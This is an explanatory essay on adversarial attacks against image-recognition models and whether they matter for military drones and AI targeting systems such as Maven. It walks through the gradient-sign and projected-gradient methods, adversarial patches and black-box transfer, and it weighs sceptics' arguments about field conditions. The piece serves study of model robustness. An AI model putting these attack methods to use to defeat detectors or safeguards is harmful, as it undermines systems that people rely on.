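# Whether laboratory adversarial attacks matter on real battlefields

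## How image recognition is attacked and how armies use it

An adversarial attack uses optimisation to alter an input to a machine-learning model, or a physical object in view of its camera, so that the model makes a mistake. Researchers first described such attacks on image recognition in 2013 and have since developed many variants, most of them tested only in experiments. Armed forces adopted image recognition over the same period. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and by 2026 Ukraine was launching thousands of strike drones that can follow a vehicle by camera. Analysts disagree over whether the laboratory attacks would work against such systems, and whether they would give an army anything that smoke, nets or radio jamming do not already provide.

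### From pixels to labels

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each pixel holds a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), or three such values if the picture is in colour. A classifier is a function that takes all of these numbers and returns one label, such as "truck" or "tank", from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks. They multiply the pixel values by numbers called weights, sum the products, pass the sums through a simple nonlinear function and repeat this over many layers. The last layer produces one number per label, and a standard formula converts these into confidence scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Developers train the network by feeding it labelled images while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label.

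A detector labels each object in an image separately, since one label for the whole image is of little use when an aerial photograph shows forty vehicles. It examines many regions and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it finds. Software then discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold the developer or user has chosen, and merges boxes that overlap on the same object.

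A detector can miss a real object (a false negative) or mark one that isn't there (a false positive). Lowering the confidence threshold for marking an object reduces the first error but increases the second. Suppose a detector gives a real truck under trees a confidence of 0.45 and a truck-shaped shed 0.55. With the threshold at 0.5, it misses the truck and marks the shed as a truck. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 recovers the truck but keeps the shed, while raising it to 0.6 removes the shed but still misses the truck. To hide the truck, an attacker only has to keep the detector's confidence below the threshold, and doesn't need to make the detector mistake the truck for something else. To make the enemy waste ammunition, an attacker has to raise the confidence for a worthless object above the threshold.

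### Following the gradient

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every sample and every network they studied, and people could hardly see it. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise was much less effective. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when noise had made them almost unreadable to people, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

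The search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is a list with one number per pixel. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter, so a negative number means that brightening the pixel lowers the loss. The training algorithm computes a similar list for the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

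Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image, J the loss, ∇J its gradient and ε the most by which any pixel may change. Because of this limit, the change is called a norm-bounded perturbation. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel changes by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

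The arithmetic fits into four pixels. Let brightness run from 0 to 1, and let a linear model decide between "vehicle" and "no vehicle" with the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 1.2

The function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score s into a confidence that the image shows a vehicle. The model labels the image "vehicle" when that confidence exceeds 0.5, which happens when s is above zero. If the image does show a vehicle, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)). The attacker sets ε to 0.1.

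| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.76 | 0.38 | −1.13 | 0.76 |
| Change | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| New brightness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The original image scores 0.5, a confidence of 0.62. The altered image scores −0.3, a confidence of 0.43, so the model labels it "no vehicle". The four changes all lowered the score, by 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 0.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Of the sixteen ways to raise or lower the four pixels by that amount, only two flip the label.

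Larger images are easier to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the attack shifts a linear model's score by ε, the change to each pixel, times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. If changing four pixels by 0.1 each shifts the score by 0.8, changing 80 pixels by 0.005 each shifts it by the same amount, provided the weights have the same average size. A change of 0.005 is little more than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The researchers tried the method on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though they noted that people can still read the digits without difficulty.

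The single step is the most damaging change possible within the limit for a linear model, but only an approximation for a deep network, because the gradient shifts as the pixels change. It still works well enough. One network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a high confidence score does not show that an image is free of tampering. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the step from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces, whereas the explanation requires the network to be linear throughout. The attack does not depend on this explanation, because it uses only the gradient.

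### What the attacker knows

The attacker needs the model's weights to compute that gradient exactly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model's design and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals but can sometimes submit images and observe the outputs. An army facing an enemy's drone would normally be limited to black-box attacks.

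An attack computed on one model might still succeed against a different model, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues discovered this too. They altered digits to fool one network and fed them to others, including networks trained on a separate half of the data, and a good share of the altered digits fooled those as well. Images computed against a network with 200 units in each hidden layer caused 20.3% errors in a similar network with 100, but only 6.6% in the opposite direction. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. The error rate depended heavily on the pair of models, ranging from 2% to 87.1% across the comparison, with the highest rate between two linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting. These models were small digit readers, and their percentages do not carry over to a military detector.

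It is also hard for an attacker to alter every pixel of an image from somebody else's camera. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that people should not notice the change. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern, confined to one area, optimised to make a model err. They pasted a patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations, and used gradients to adjust only the patch's pixels until the classifier tended to label the image "toaster" whatever the background. They then printed the patch on an ordinary colour printer. A classifier that had labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker lay beside the banana. A patch computed on four models also worked on a fifth that they had not used to compute it, though the patch had to be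 larger. Against a commercial phone app, they saw some effect only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture.

Brown and colleagues attributed the result to the classifier having to give one label for the whole scene, which led it to label the most conspicuous item. They expected a detector to draw a separate box around the patch, label it "toaster", and detect other objects as usual. A patch of that kind on a tank would not hide the tank. Later researchers therefore optimised patterns against detectors directly. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) lists vehicle detection, security surveillance and remote sensing among the tasks that researchers have attacked with physical objects.

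### Three military uses

Armies first used image recognition to sort surveillance imagery, because they collect far more than people can look at. An executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites that estimate and describes Maven, the system the United States uses to handle this volume. Its models find and label possible targets in satellite images and drone video, marking each with a yellow box on the user's screen. The user can select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same display. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of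 its war with Iran in 2026. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

People remain at two points in this chain. Analysts are responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, according to CSIS, and a user orders the strike. But the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, now puts a notice on some of its intelligence to warn readers that it is machine-generated and that no human has handled it, Freedberg (2025) reported. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets, which is one every 3.6 seconds for a single unit.

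A false negative at this stage can go unnoticed. Analysts who rely on the boxes to decide where to look will at least see a false positive, but nothing prompts them to examine an image without a box.

In the second use, the detector helps a drone operator. Ukrainian and Russian pilots steer small explosive first-person-view (FPV) drones by live video from the drone's camera, often over a poor link and under great stress. As a speaker explains in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, makers add recognition to such a drone by attaching a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, whose software helps the pilot spot an object and lock onto it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) put the average range of recognition in combat at 1 km, up from 300 metres, and at 2 km in the best conditions. Kateryna Bondar, the former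 adviser to the Ukrainian government who wrote the report, also credited the software with seeing through decoys and camouflage that deceive the eye. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025), which covered her report, Ukraine built these systems on publicly available models, so an opponent can download much the same models.

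Here the pilot picks the target. The software marks possible targets with boxes, but the pilot can ignore a box or notice a vehicle the software missed.

The third use is terminal guidance, which lets a drone steer itself through the last seconds before impact, when jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, explained the procedure in an interview that El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relayed in August 2026. The operator marks a target on the video, and the software tracks it and corrects the drone's course. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the target. According to Kirichenko (2025), terminal guidance raises the accuracy of FPV drones from 30–50% to around 80%. Such figures come from people close to the war, and nobody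 has published a controlled comparison, but the spread of the technology suggests that units find it useful.

Target lock can work without a detector. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said in June 2025 that drones with target lock memorise an image of the target and follow it even as it moves, but could not yet tell targets apart on their own. Such a tracker compares the current camera image with one from a moment earlier. It does not need to recognise the target as a truck, so a pattern that stops a detector from recognising trucks may not affect it, and could even help it by providing a distinctive surface to follow. Researchers have also attacked trackers, but that is a separate problem from hiding an object from a detector.

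The newest drones again use a detector in the last stage. According to the defence publisher Janes (2026), the Hornet, an American-designed drone with a range of more than 200 km, has an optical system that detects, tracks and engages targets autonomously. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 of them in three months and that most strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that the drone acquires targets at an average distance of only 300 to 500 metres and has missed when the automatic lock failed to account for small obstacles.

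Accounts conflict over who chooses the Hornet's target. Zhluktenko said that every system now in use keeps significant human involvement, above all in the choice of target. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24, in a report carried by Modern Ghana as *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, that the drone can "independently select its target" and recognise a Russian truck without any connection to the pilot. Both may be right if they are describing different ways of flying the drone. An officer quoted in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* described commanders who divide a road into sections, assign each to a unit and send drones there in "hunting mode", while intelligence staff set the priorities among types of target. In that arrangement, people choose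 the road and the type of vehicle, but the detector selects the particular truck if the link is down when one comes into view.

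## Adversarial patterns, camouflage, decoys and jamming told apart

A truck driver on a road patrolled by drones that use software to detect targets can try to avoid a strike by covering the truck with a pattern computed to fool the detection software, painting it in colours no army uses, draping it in netting or driving behind smoke. Some writers call only the computed pattern an adversarial attack, while others use the term for anything meant to make the software err. Analysts who agree on the facts of a war can therefore disagree about whether adversarial attacks matter in it.

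We can sort these measures by whether someone optimised them against a model and whether they also fool a human who looks at the same image.

| Measure | Optimised against a model? | Fools a human who looks? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised pattern | Yes | Usually not | A printed patch computed on a detector |
| Unusual appearance | No | No | A truck in random bright stripes |
| Conventional camouflage and decoys | No | Yes | Netting over a truck, an inflatable tank |
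| Denial of signals | No | Blocks the view instead | Smoke, radar jamming |

An optimised pattern comes from a search that uses a model's gradient or scores. An unusual appearance requires no computation. It works by making an object out of distribution, or unlike the model's training data, though a person still recognises the object.

Conventional camouflage and decoys aim to fool the human eye. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a US Marine Corps thesis, Strom (2021) points out that they usually involve large changes, such as face paint or a tank covered in foliage. He thought that AI might see through some of them or might make the same mistake as people, and he called for research to find out.

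Like a net, smoke is not optimised and defeats humans as well as models. Unlike a net, it leaves no usable image for either to mislabel, and the observer usually knows that something is blocking the view. Jamming a radar with noise has a similar effect. Jamming a drone's radio link cuts off the pilot, but an onboard detector still has a clear picture.

Whether an adversarial pattern fools people depends on how long they look. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that camouflage, disguises, smoke and mirrors deceive people, and that people short of time may misread even images with small adversarial changes. At the pace Army leaders want, staff would have only seconds for each target. They may never look at a truck if the detector draws no box around it, so a garish pattern can still hide the truck even if it would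 not fool someone who looked.

Where a human is also watching, an attacker who can fool both the human and the model has little reason to fool only the model. Gilmer and colleagues considered a checkpoint with a face-recognition camera and a guard. Other researchers had deceived such software with printed spectacle frames, but Gilmer and colleagues argued that an intruder would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also deceives the guard. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues make the same argument about radar in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND Corporation report. A transmitter that can insert false information anywhere in a radar image could conceal an object from both analysts and software, so inserting noise that fools only the software would make no sense.

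The argument is weaker when the attacker needs people to understand the signal. In another of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a speaker on the radio tries to defeat the enemy's automatic transcription, but his own side still has to understand him. A large vehicle on an open road may also be impossible to disguise convincingly, and a pattern that works only on the model would then be better than nothing.

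### Hard cases

Bold stripes that a soldier paints on a truck without consulting any model count as unusual appearance, even if they look exactly like an adversarial pattern. The striped Russian trucks seen in Ukraine in 2026 fit this description if an aerospace expert quoted in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* is right that the paint puts them out of distribution but a human easily detects the disguise. A photograph can't settle whether the stripes are an adversarial pattern, because it doesn't show how the painter chose them. The "dazzle" paint that navies put on ships from 1917 looked similar but was conventional camouflage. It was meant to make submarine commanders misjudge a ship's speed and direction, according to Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems*.

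Now suppose the soldier paints ten trucks in ten random schemes, photographs them from the air, runs the pictures through a detector and keeps the scheme it detects with the lowest confidence. Optimisation against a model is a matter of degree, and this is a crude case, with ten tries and no gradient. It still counts as an adversarial attack, though probably a weak one, because the soldier used the model's output to choose the design.

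A decoy can be tuned in the same way. For example, a workshop could build five versions of an inflatable tank, photograph each from the air and run the photographs through a public detector. If the detector's confidence ranged from 0.45 to 0.80, the workshop would mass-produce the version that scored 0.80. This version would be both an adversarial attack and a decoy, because it is optimised against a detector and also fools humans. The table has no row for this combination.

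Under US doctrine, the object would still be a decoy even if the workshop kept tuning it until it no longer looked like a tank to a person. The definition, which Robitaille (2025) quotes in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European land-force commanders, covers imitations intended to deceive surveillance devices as well as those intended to mislead the enemy's evaluation. But a high detector score would not be enough against every opponent. Robitaille says that a decoy has to reproduce the real equipment's heat and radar signatures as well as its appearance, and that soldiers have to put it somewhere plausible. Some of the Serbian army's decoys in Kosovo in 1999 were implausibly placed, such as inflatable bridges where there were no roads.

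Whether using a radar reflector counts as an adversarial attack depends on how its position is chosen. A corner reflector is a cheap metal object that returns a radar beam so strongly that the bright spot can obscure whatever is next to it. A soldier who puts one beside a truck is denying the radar a usable signal. Zhang and colleagues computed, for a few images, the positions of three reflectors that would most increase a model's loss. An army that placed reflectors according to such a calculation would be carrying out an adversarial attack.

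Eight Marines evaded an AI detection system without optimising anything against it. Paul Scharre describes the test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on the account of Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, DARPA was developing software to detect people approaching a squad in a city. The Marines spent six days walking in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, Root challenged them to touch the system's robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

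The box and the somersaults are examples of unusual appearance. A human guard would have been unlikely to overlook a box with people giggling inside it, especially in the middle of a roundabout, where HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* places the sensor. The fir tree is closer to conventional camouflage, because a person might take it for an ordinary tree, at least until it moved.

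The story is an anecdote about one system and eight men who had just spent six days supplying its training data, which gave them a familiarity with it that an enemy would not normally have. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the test does not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The test does show that people can defeat a detector without computing anything, by moving or looking unlike its training data, but it provides no evidence about printed patterns.

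### The narrow and broad senses

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. They object that much of the literature restricts the idea to small changes to images the model already classified correctly. They arrange attackers by how much freedom they have. At one extreme, the attacker can make only changes that no human can detect, and at the other he can submit anything he likes. A spammer is in between, because his message can look strange but still has to deliver the advertisement. The truck driver is in a similar position, because his truck can look as odd as he wants but still has to carry its load.

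Zhang and colleagues define adversarial attacks more narrowly, as AI-based techniques for fooling classifiers. They say in a note that decoys and deception also count, but leave them out of the study. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines adversarial examples as samples that are similar to the original but change the model's prediction. Yet its real-world examples of attacks include people who wore masks or wigs to get past the face-recognition service ID.me and claim unemployment benefits, although nobody had optimized the wigs to fool a model.

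An adversarial attack in the narrow sense is something optimised against a model, while in the broad sense it is any input that an opponent designs to make the model err, including a cardboard box or a net if it has that effect. The claim that adversarial attacks do not matter could be true in the narrow sense and false in the broad one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, partly because opponents often have cheaper and more effective techniques that are not adversarial in the narrow sense. If those techniques make a detector miss a truck, the detector is still vulnerable to an opponent.

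Civilian attackers seem to follow this pattern. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, and none had used optimisation. But the sample contained only cases in which the detector was unsure, so it would have missed an optimised attack that produced wrong labels with high confidence, as Goodfellow and colleagues' did. The study is therefore better evidence that attackers use simple methods than that they don't use optimised ones.

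The distinction also affects what a defender should do. Keeping a model's weights secret makes it harder to compute a gradient but doesn't help against a cardboard box. Training on more varied images of people might help against the box, but a detector that recognizes people in unusual postures could still be fooled by a computed pattern.

### The sceptic's argument

The sceptical case is about the narrow sense. Its conclusion is that optimised attacks add little to the dangers a fielded military system already faces. It has six premises:

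1. Laboratory threat models, which state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, grant powers that a wartime attacker lacks, such as the power to alter every pixel of the enemy's image.
2. Patterns lose their effect between the screen and the field, where distance, angle and light change what the camera records.
3. The attacker cannot learn enough about the enemy's model to compute a pattern that reliably fools it.
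4. One model's error does not defeat the system, which can also draw on other sensors and on human operators.
5. Cheaper means, such as smoke, nets and ordinary decoys, do the same job.
6. What works is soon trained away, because the defender adds examples of the attack to the training data.

Zhang and colleagues offer some support for every premise, though they tested only a few combinations of models and attacks and warned that new attacks keep appearing. Gilmer and colleagues had earlier objected to unrealistic threat models and used civilian examples to argue that attackers have easier options. Researchers had put stickers on stop signs to fool the software of self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues replied that knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and fools the software every time.

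Three of the premises describe obstacles that an attack has to pass in turn: field conditions, the unknown model and the rest of the system. Suppose, for illustration, that a pattern has an independent 50% chance of passing each one, so it succeeds one time in eight. If the sceptic is wrong about one obstacle and the pattern always passes it, the rate rises only to one in four, so refuting a single premise may not refute the conclusion. However, the chances may not be independent, because a pattern optimised over many models and viewing angles might do better against both the unknown model and field conditions.

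Even a pattern that works one time in eight could be worth using if it costs no more than a coat of paint. The premise about cheaper means matters here because it compares the pattern with what an army would otherwise do. A truck that already has a net gains from a pattern only when the net would have failed. But the same premise also weakens the conclusion in its broad sense. The more easily nets and ordinary decoys defeat a detector, the less an opponent needs an optimised pattern, and the less the user can rely on the detector.

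The premise about the whole system also fits hiding better than deception. A second sensor may find a truck that the camera's model missed. But when a pattern makes the model report tanks that do not exist, a human who rejects every one still loses the time spent checking. Zhang and colleagues recognised that many false positives could overwhelm human reviewers, but they studied only hiding and left deception for future work.

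## The assumptions of laboratory attacks and the case against them

Most laboratory work on fooling image recognition lets the attacker slightly change every pixel of a digital image. Researchers like this threat model because they can state it in one line of mathematics and score the results automatically. Critics object that it does not describe any real attacker, such as a soldier trying to hide a truck.

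### The norm-bounded threat model

Let x be an image, y its correct label and L the model's loss. The attacker looks for the change d that solves

maximise L(x + d, y) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖d‖ is a single number that measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Two norms are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value in the image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary distance extended from three dimensions to thousands.

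A typical limit is ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Each value may then rise or fall by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, so 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that researchers often use for tests, has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each at three values per pixel. If the attacker shifts every value by the full 8 steps, the L2 norm of the change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, for an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. In the L∞ norm, however, the white dot is about 32 times as large as the other change, so a limit of 8/255 allows a faint haze over the whole picture but not the dot.

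Finding the best possible change is hard, so researchers approximate it. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the fast gradient sign step many times:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, the clip function resets it to the nearest permitted value. With a step of 2/255, a value that starts at 120 and has a positive gradient throughout goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then stays at 128.

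In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues ran PGD with these settings against a network trained on CIFAR-10, which cut its accuracy from 93.07% to 2.25%. A second network had been trained on adversarial images, a defence called adversarial training. It was 51.59% accurate under attack, but only 82.60% accurate on unaltered images.

Such results rest on four assumptions:

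- The attacker can change pixels after the camera has captured the image and before the model receives it.
- The image is fixed, so the angle, distance and light do not change once the attacker has computed d.
- The change has to be too small for a person to notice.
- The attacker usually knows the model's weights and can compute the gradient exactly.

An attack can fail when the model receives a photo of the altered image instead of the image file itself. In a demonstration by Mathis Hammel, a classifier labelled an altered image of a stop sign "speed limit 50" with 99.9% confidence when it received the file, but "stop" with 97.6% confidence when it received a smartphone photo of the same image.

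### What an attacker needs

Gilmer and colleagues found this threat model in well over fifty papers on defences. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that no human could detect, and did not find a compelling one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that compares his stream with the original, but he can do this by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because viewers who want to see the match will tolerate it. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets gains little from a number plate that only software misreads, since a person may review the photo. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in the photo would work better. An inconspicuous change often helps an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but he can still use a conspicuous one if he has to.

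The norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most images it is a large change in any of these norms. Two changes with the same L2 norm can also look very different, like the haze and the white dot.

Gilmer and colleagues also proposed the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model misclassifies the image anyway. Many defences make this more likely to succeed. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered images from 6.93% to 17.40%, so the attack would succeed two and a half times as often.

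We can use the same figures to calculate when adversarial training reduces the total number of errors. Let q be the share of images that an attacker alters with PGD. The ordinary network's overall accuracy is 93.07(1 − q) + 2.25q, and the adversarially trained network's is 82.60(1 − q) + 51.59q. The trained network therefore makes fewer errors only if the attacker alters more than about 17.5% of the images. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a similar comparison for another defence, which was beneficial only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. These calculations count every error equally, but an army might accept more errors on ordinary trucks to find the few that the enemy has tried hardest to hide.

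### Evidence from working systems

Gilmer and colleagues reasoned from scenarios. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues instead looked at what attackers had done. They concluded that attackers use simple tactics, which is why security staff have not made defences against adversarial attacks a priority. They found no incident involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. In their phishing study, which NIST describes, most of the pages that confused the detector were simply out of distribution.

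Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose internals they could not see. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of a black-box attack in queries, but the contest suggests that people's time can matter more. Of the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in money, and none counted working time.

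Attackers also have to get past more than the model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which do not use machine learning, and a spammer has to pass all of them. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that some systems give an attacker no usable feedback, and that he may not even know a model has analysed what he did. Similarly, a truck driver under a drone may get no usable feedback and may not know whether a model has analysed the drone's images of his truck.

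This evidence is entirely civilian, and it may miss some computed attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". Victims may not recognise a computed attack as one, and the incident database can only contain failures that somebody noticed and reported. Armies also have different incentives from criminals. A phishing gang drops a method that costs more than it earns, whereas an army might pay engineers for months to protect one air-defence battery.

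Later papers on computer security have mostly accepted the critique. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) cites it when advising testers to start with simple techniques and attack the whole system, as real adversaries are more likely to do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to software that detects network intrusions. Real attackers do not have that software's gradients, and its operators do not let outsiders query it. The paper describes blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries, as the most practical attack. A soldier who paints random stripes on a truck is making a blind change.

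*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes, keep the one that misleads the model most and repeat. The paper assumes that this search would otherwise resemble its own gradient attack. If so, evidence that attackers don't compute gradients matters less. But the search requires the model's output after each try, and an enemy drone does not provide it. Even attackers who can query a model may do worse than the literature implies. Published black-box attacks are reported to succeed more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, they are less effective against commercial cloud services, because common mistakes in the experiments inflate the published figures.

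### The attacker who is already inside

Changing pixels after capture requires access to the system that carries them, and an attacker with that access may have better options. Eykholt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2023 paper about a hospital, where a nurse or doctor makes extra requests to hide the opening of a patient's record from a model that detects suspicious access. The attack assumes that this person knows the model's internals and much of the hospital's access log, which averages 82,498 entries a week. The partial-knowledge version needs 30% of those entries, or 24,749, but a doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would know of about 140. In practice the attacker would need help from the technical staff, who could bypass the model altogether.

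Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about military imagery. To alter the pixels, an enemy would first have to break into the American network, and could then launch more destructive attacks. The researchers therefore excluded digitally delivered attacks from their assessment and assumed that the enemy has to change physical objects or signals. Once inside the network, an intruder who wanted to hide a truck could delete the detector's box or replace the new image with last week's, which would also deceive an analyst.

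The argument is strong but not conclusive. Zhang and colleagues note that an intruder could manipulate data subtly while keeping his access. If he wanted to stay in the network for months, he might rather make the model miss a truck than delete a file, because the missed truck would look like an ordinary model error and the missing file would start an investigation. Even so, the army's main problem would be the break-in, and securing the network would protect against both subtle and crude methods.

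People have bypassed a camera to attack a recognition model when they controlled the device. Eykholt and colleagues describe two fraudsters in China who in 2018 used a modified phone to feed synthetic faces directly into a face-recognition app and issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. They could do this because they had physical access to the phone, which the truck driver doesn't have to the drone.

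### The soldier's version of the problem

The soldier can change only the truck and the ground around it. He doesn't control the enemy camera's distance or angle, or the light. His pattern doesn't have to be imperceptible, although a conspicuous one may attract a human observer. He seldom knows the model's weights, which can weaken his attack. When Eykholt and colleagues attacked their ordinary network using only its outputs, its accuracy fell to 42.67%, compared with 2.25% when they used its weights.

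His task can be written in the same form as the laboratory one. Let p be a pattern that he is able to print or paint, v a view of the truck and r(p, v) the image that the camera records. He wants to

maximise the average of L(r(p, v), y) over all likely views v

Someone painting a truck to hide it from the enemy isn't bound by the laboratory limit ε, but they can change only the parts of the image that show painted surfaces, and the same pattern has to work for every view. They can turn a green truck white, which a limit of 8/255 forbids, but they can't lay a faint haze over the road and the trees, which it allows. The laboratory figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what they could achieve. A fall in accuracy to 2.25% doesn't show that a painted truck would disappear from the enemy's screen, and a defence that holds at 8/255 doesn't show that it would stay visible.

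An attack can be much stronger if it doesn't have to be imperceptible. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which was designed to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered the background pixels without limit but left the digit readable, the model got every image wrong. They also drew straight lines across digits at random angles, which required no knowledge of the model and caused an error after a median of six queries. Handwritten digits are a much easier target than aerial photographs, and these attackers still controlled the pixels, but the experiment shows that a model can resist small changes and still fail on large ones.

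### Reasons to keep the laboratory tests

Researchers can defend the norm-bounded threat model as a measuring tool without claiming that any enemy will attack that way. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the metric, meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, according to the 2018 critique, which Goodfellow co-wrote. A sufficiently small change should not alter what an image shows, so researchers can reuse the original label without having a person check it. A shared metric also lets them compare defences. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes RobustBench, a benchmark that tracks progress by measuring models' accuracy under a standard attack called AutoAttack.

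A metric is useful only if it tracks what people care about. Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that solutions to the toy problem would carry over to others, but by 2018 the best ones trained directly on the metric and did not seem to protect against other kinds of attack. His co-authors argued that a model that makes more mistakes overall should be easier to attack, but Goodfellow thought it mattered more whether an attacker can find a mistake easily, repeat it and expect other models to share it. Norm-bounded tests reveal mistakes of that kind. The distinction matters a great deal to an army, which could plan a convoy around a pattern that fooled an enemy detector every time but not around the detector's random misses.

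A second argument for the tests concerns the strength of the enemy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and circumvented seven. Those seven had made the gradient hard to use without removing the model's mistakes. The paper concluded that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. This standard seems reasonable for a military system, since a state can employ specialists and try to steal the model's weights. Secrets also leak without espionage. Eykholt and colleagues cite Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces and left source code and security credentials on a misconfigured server.

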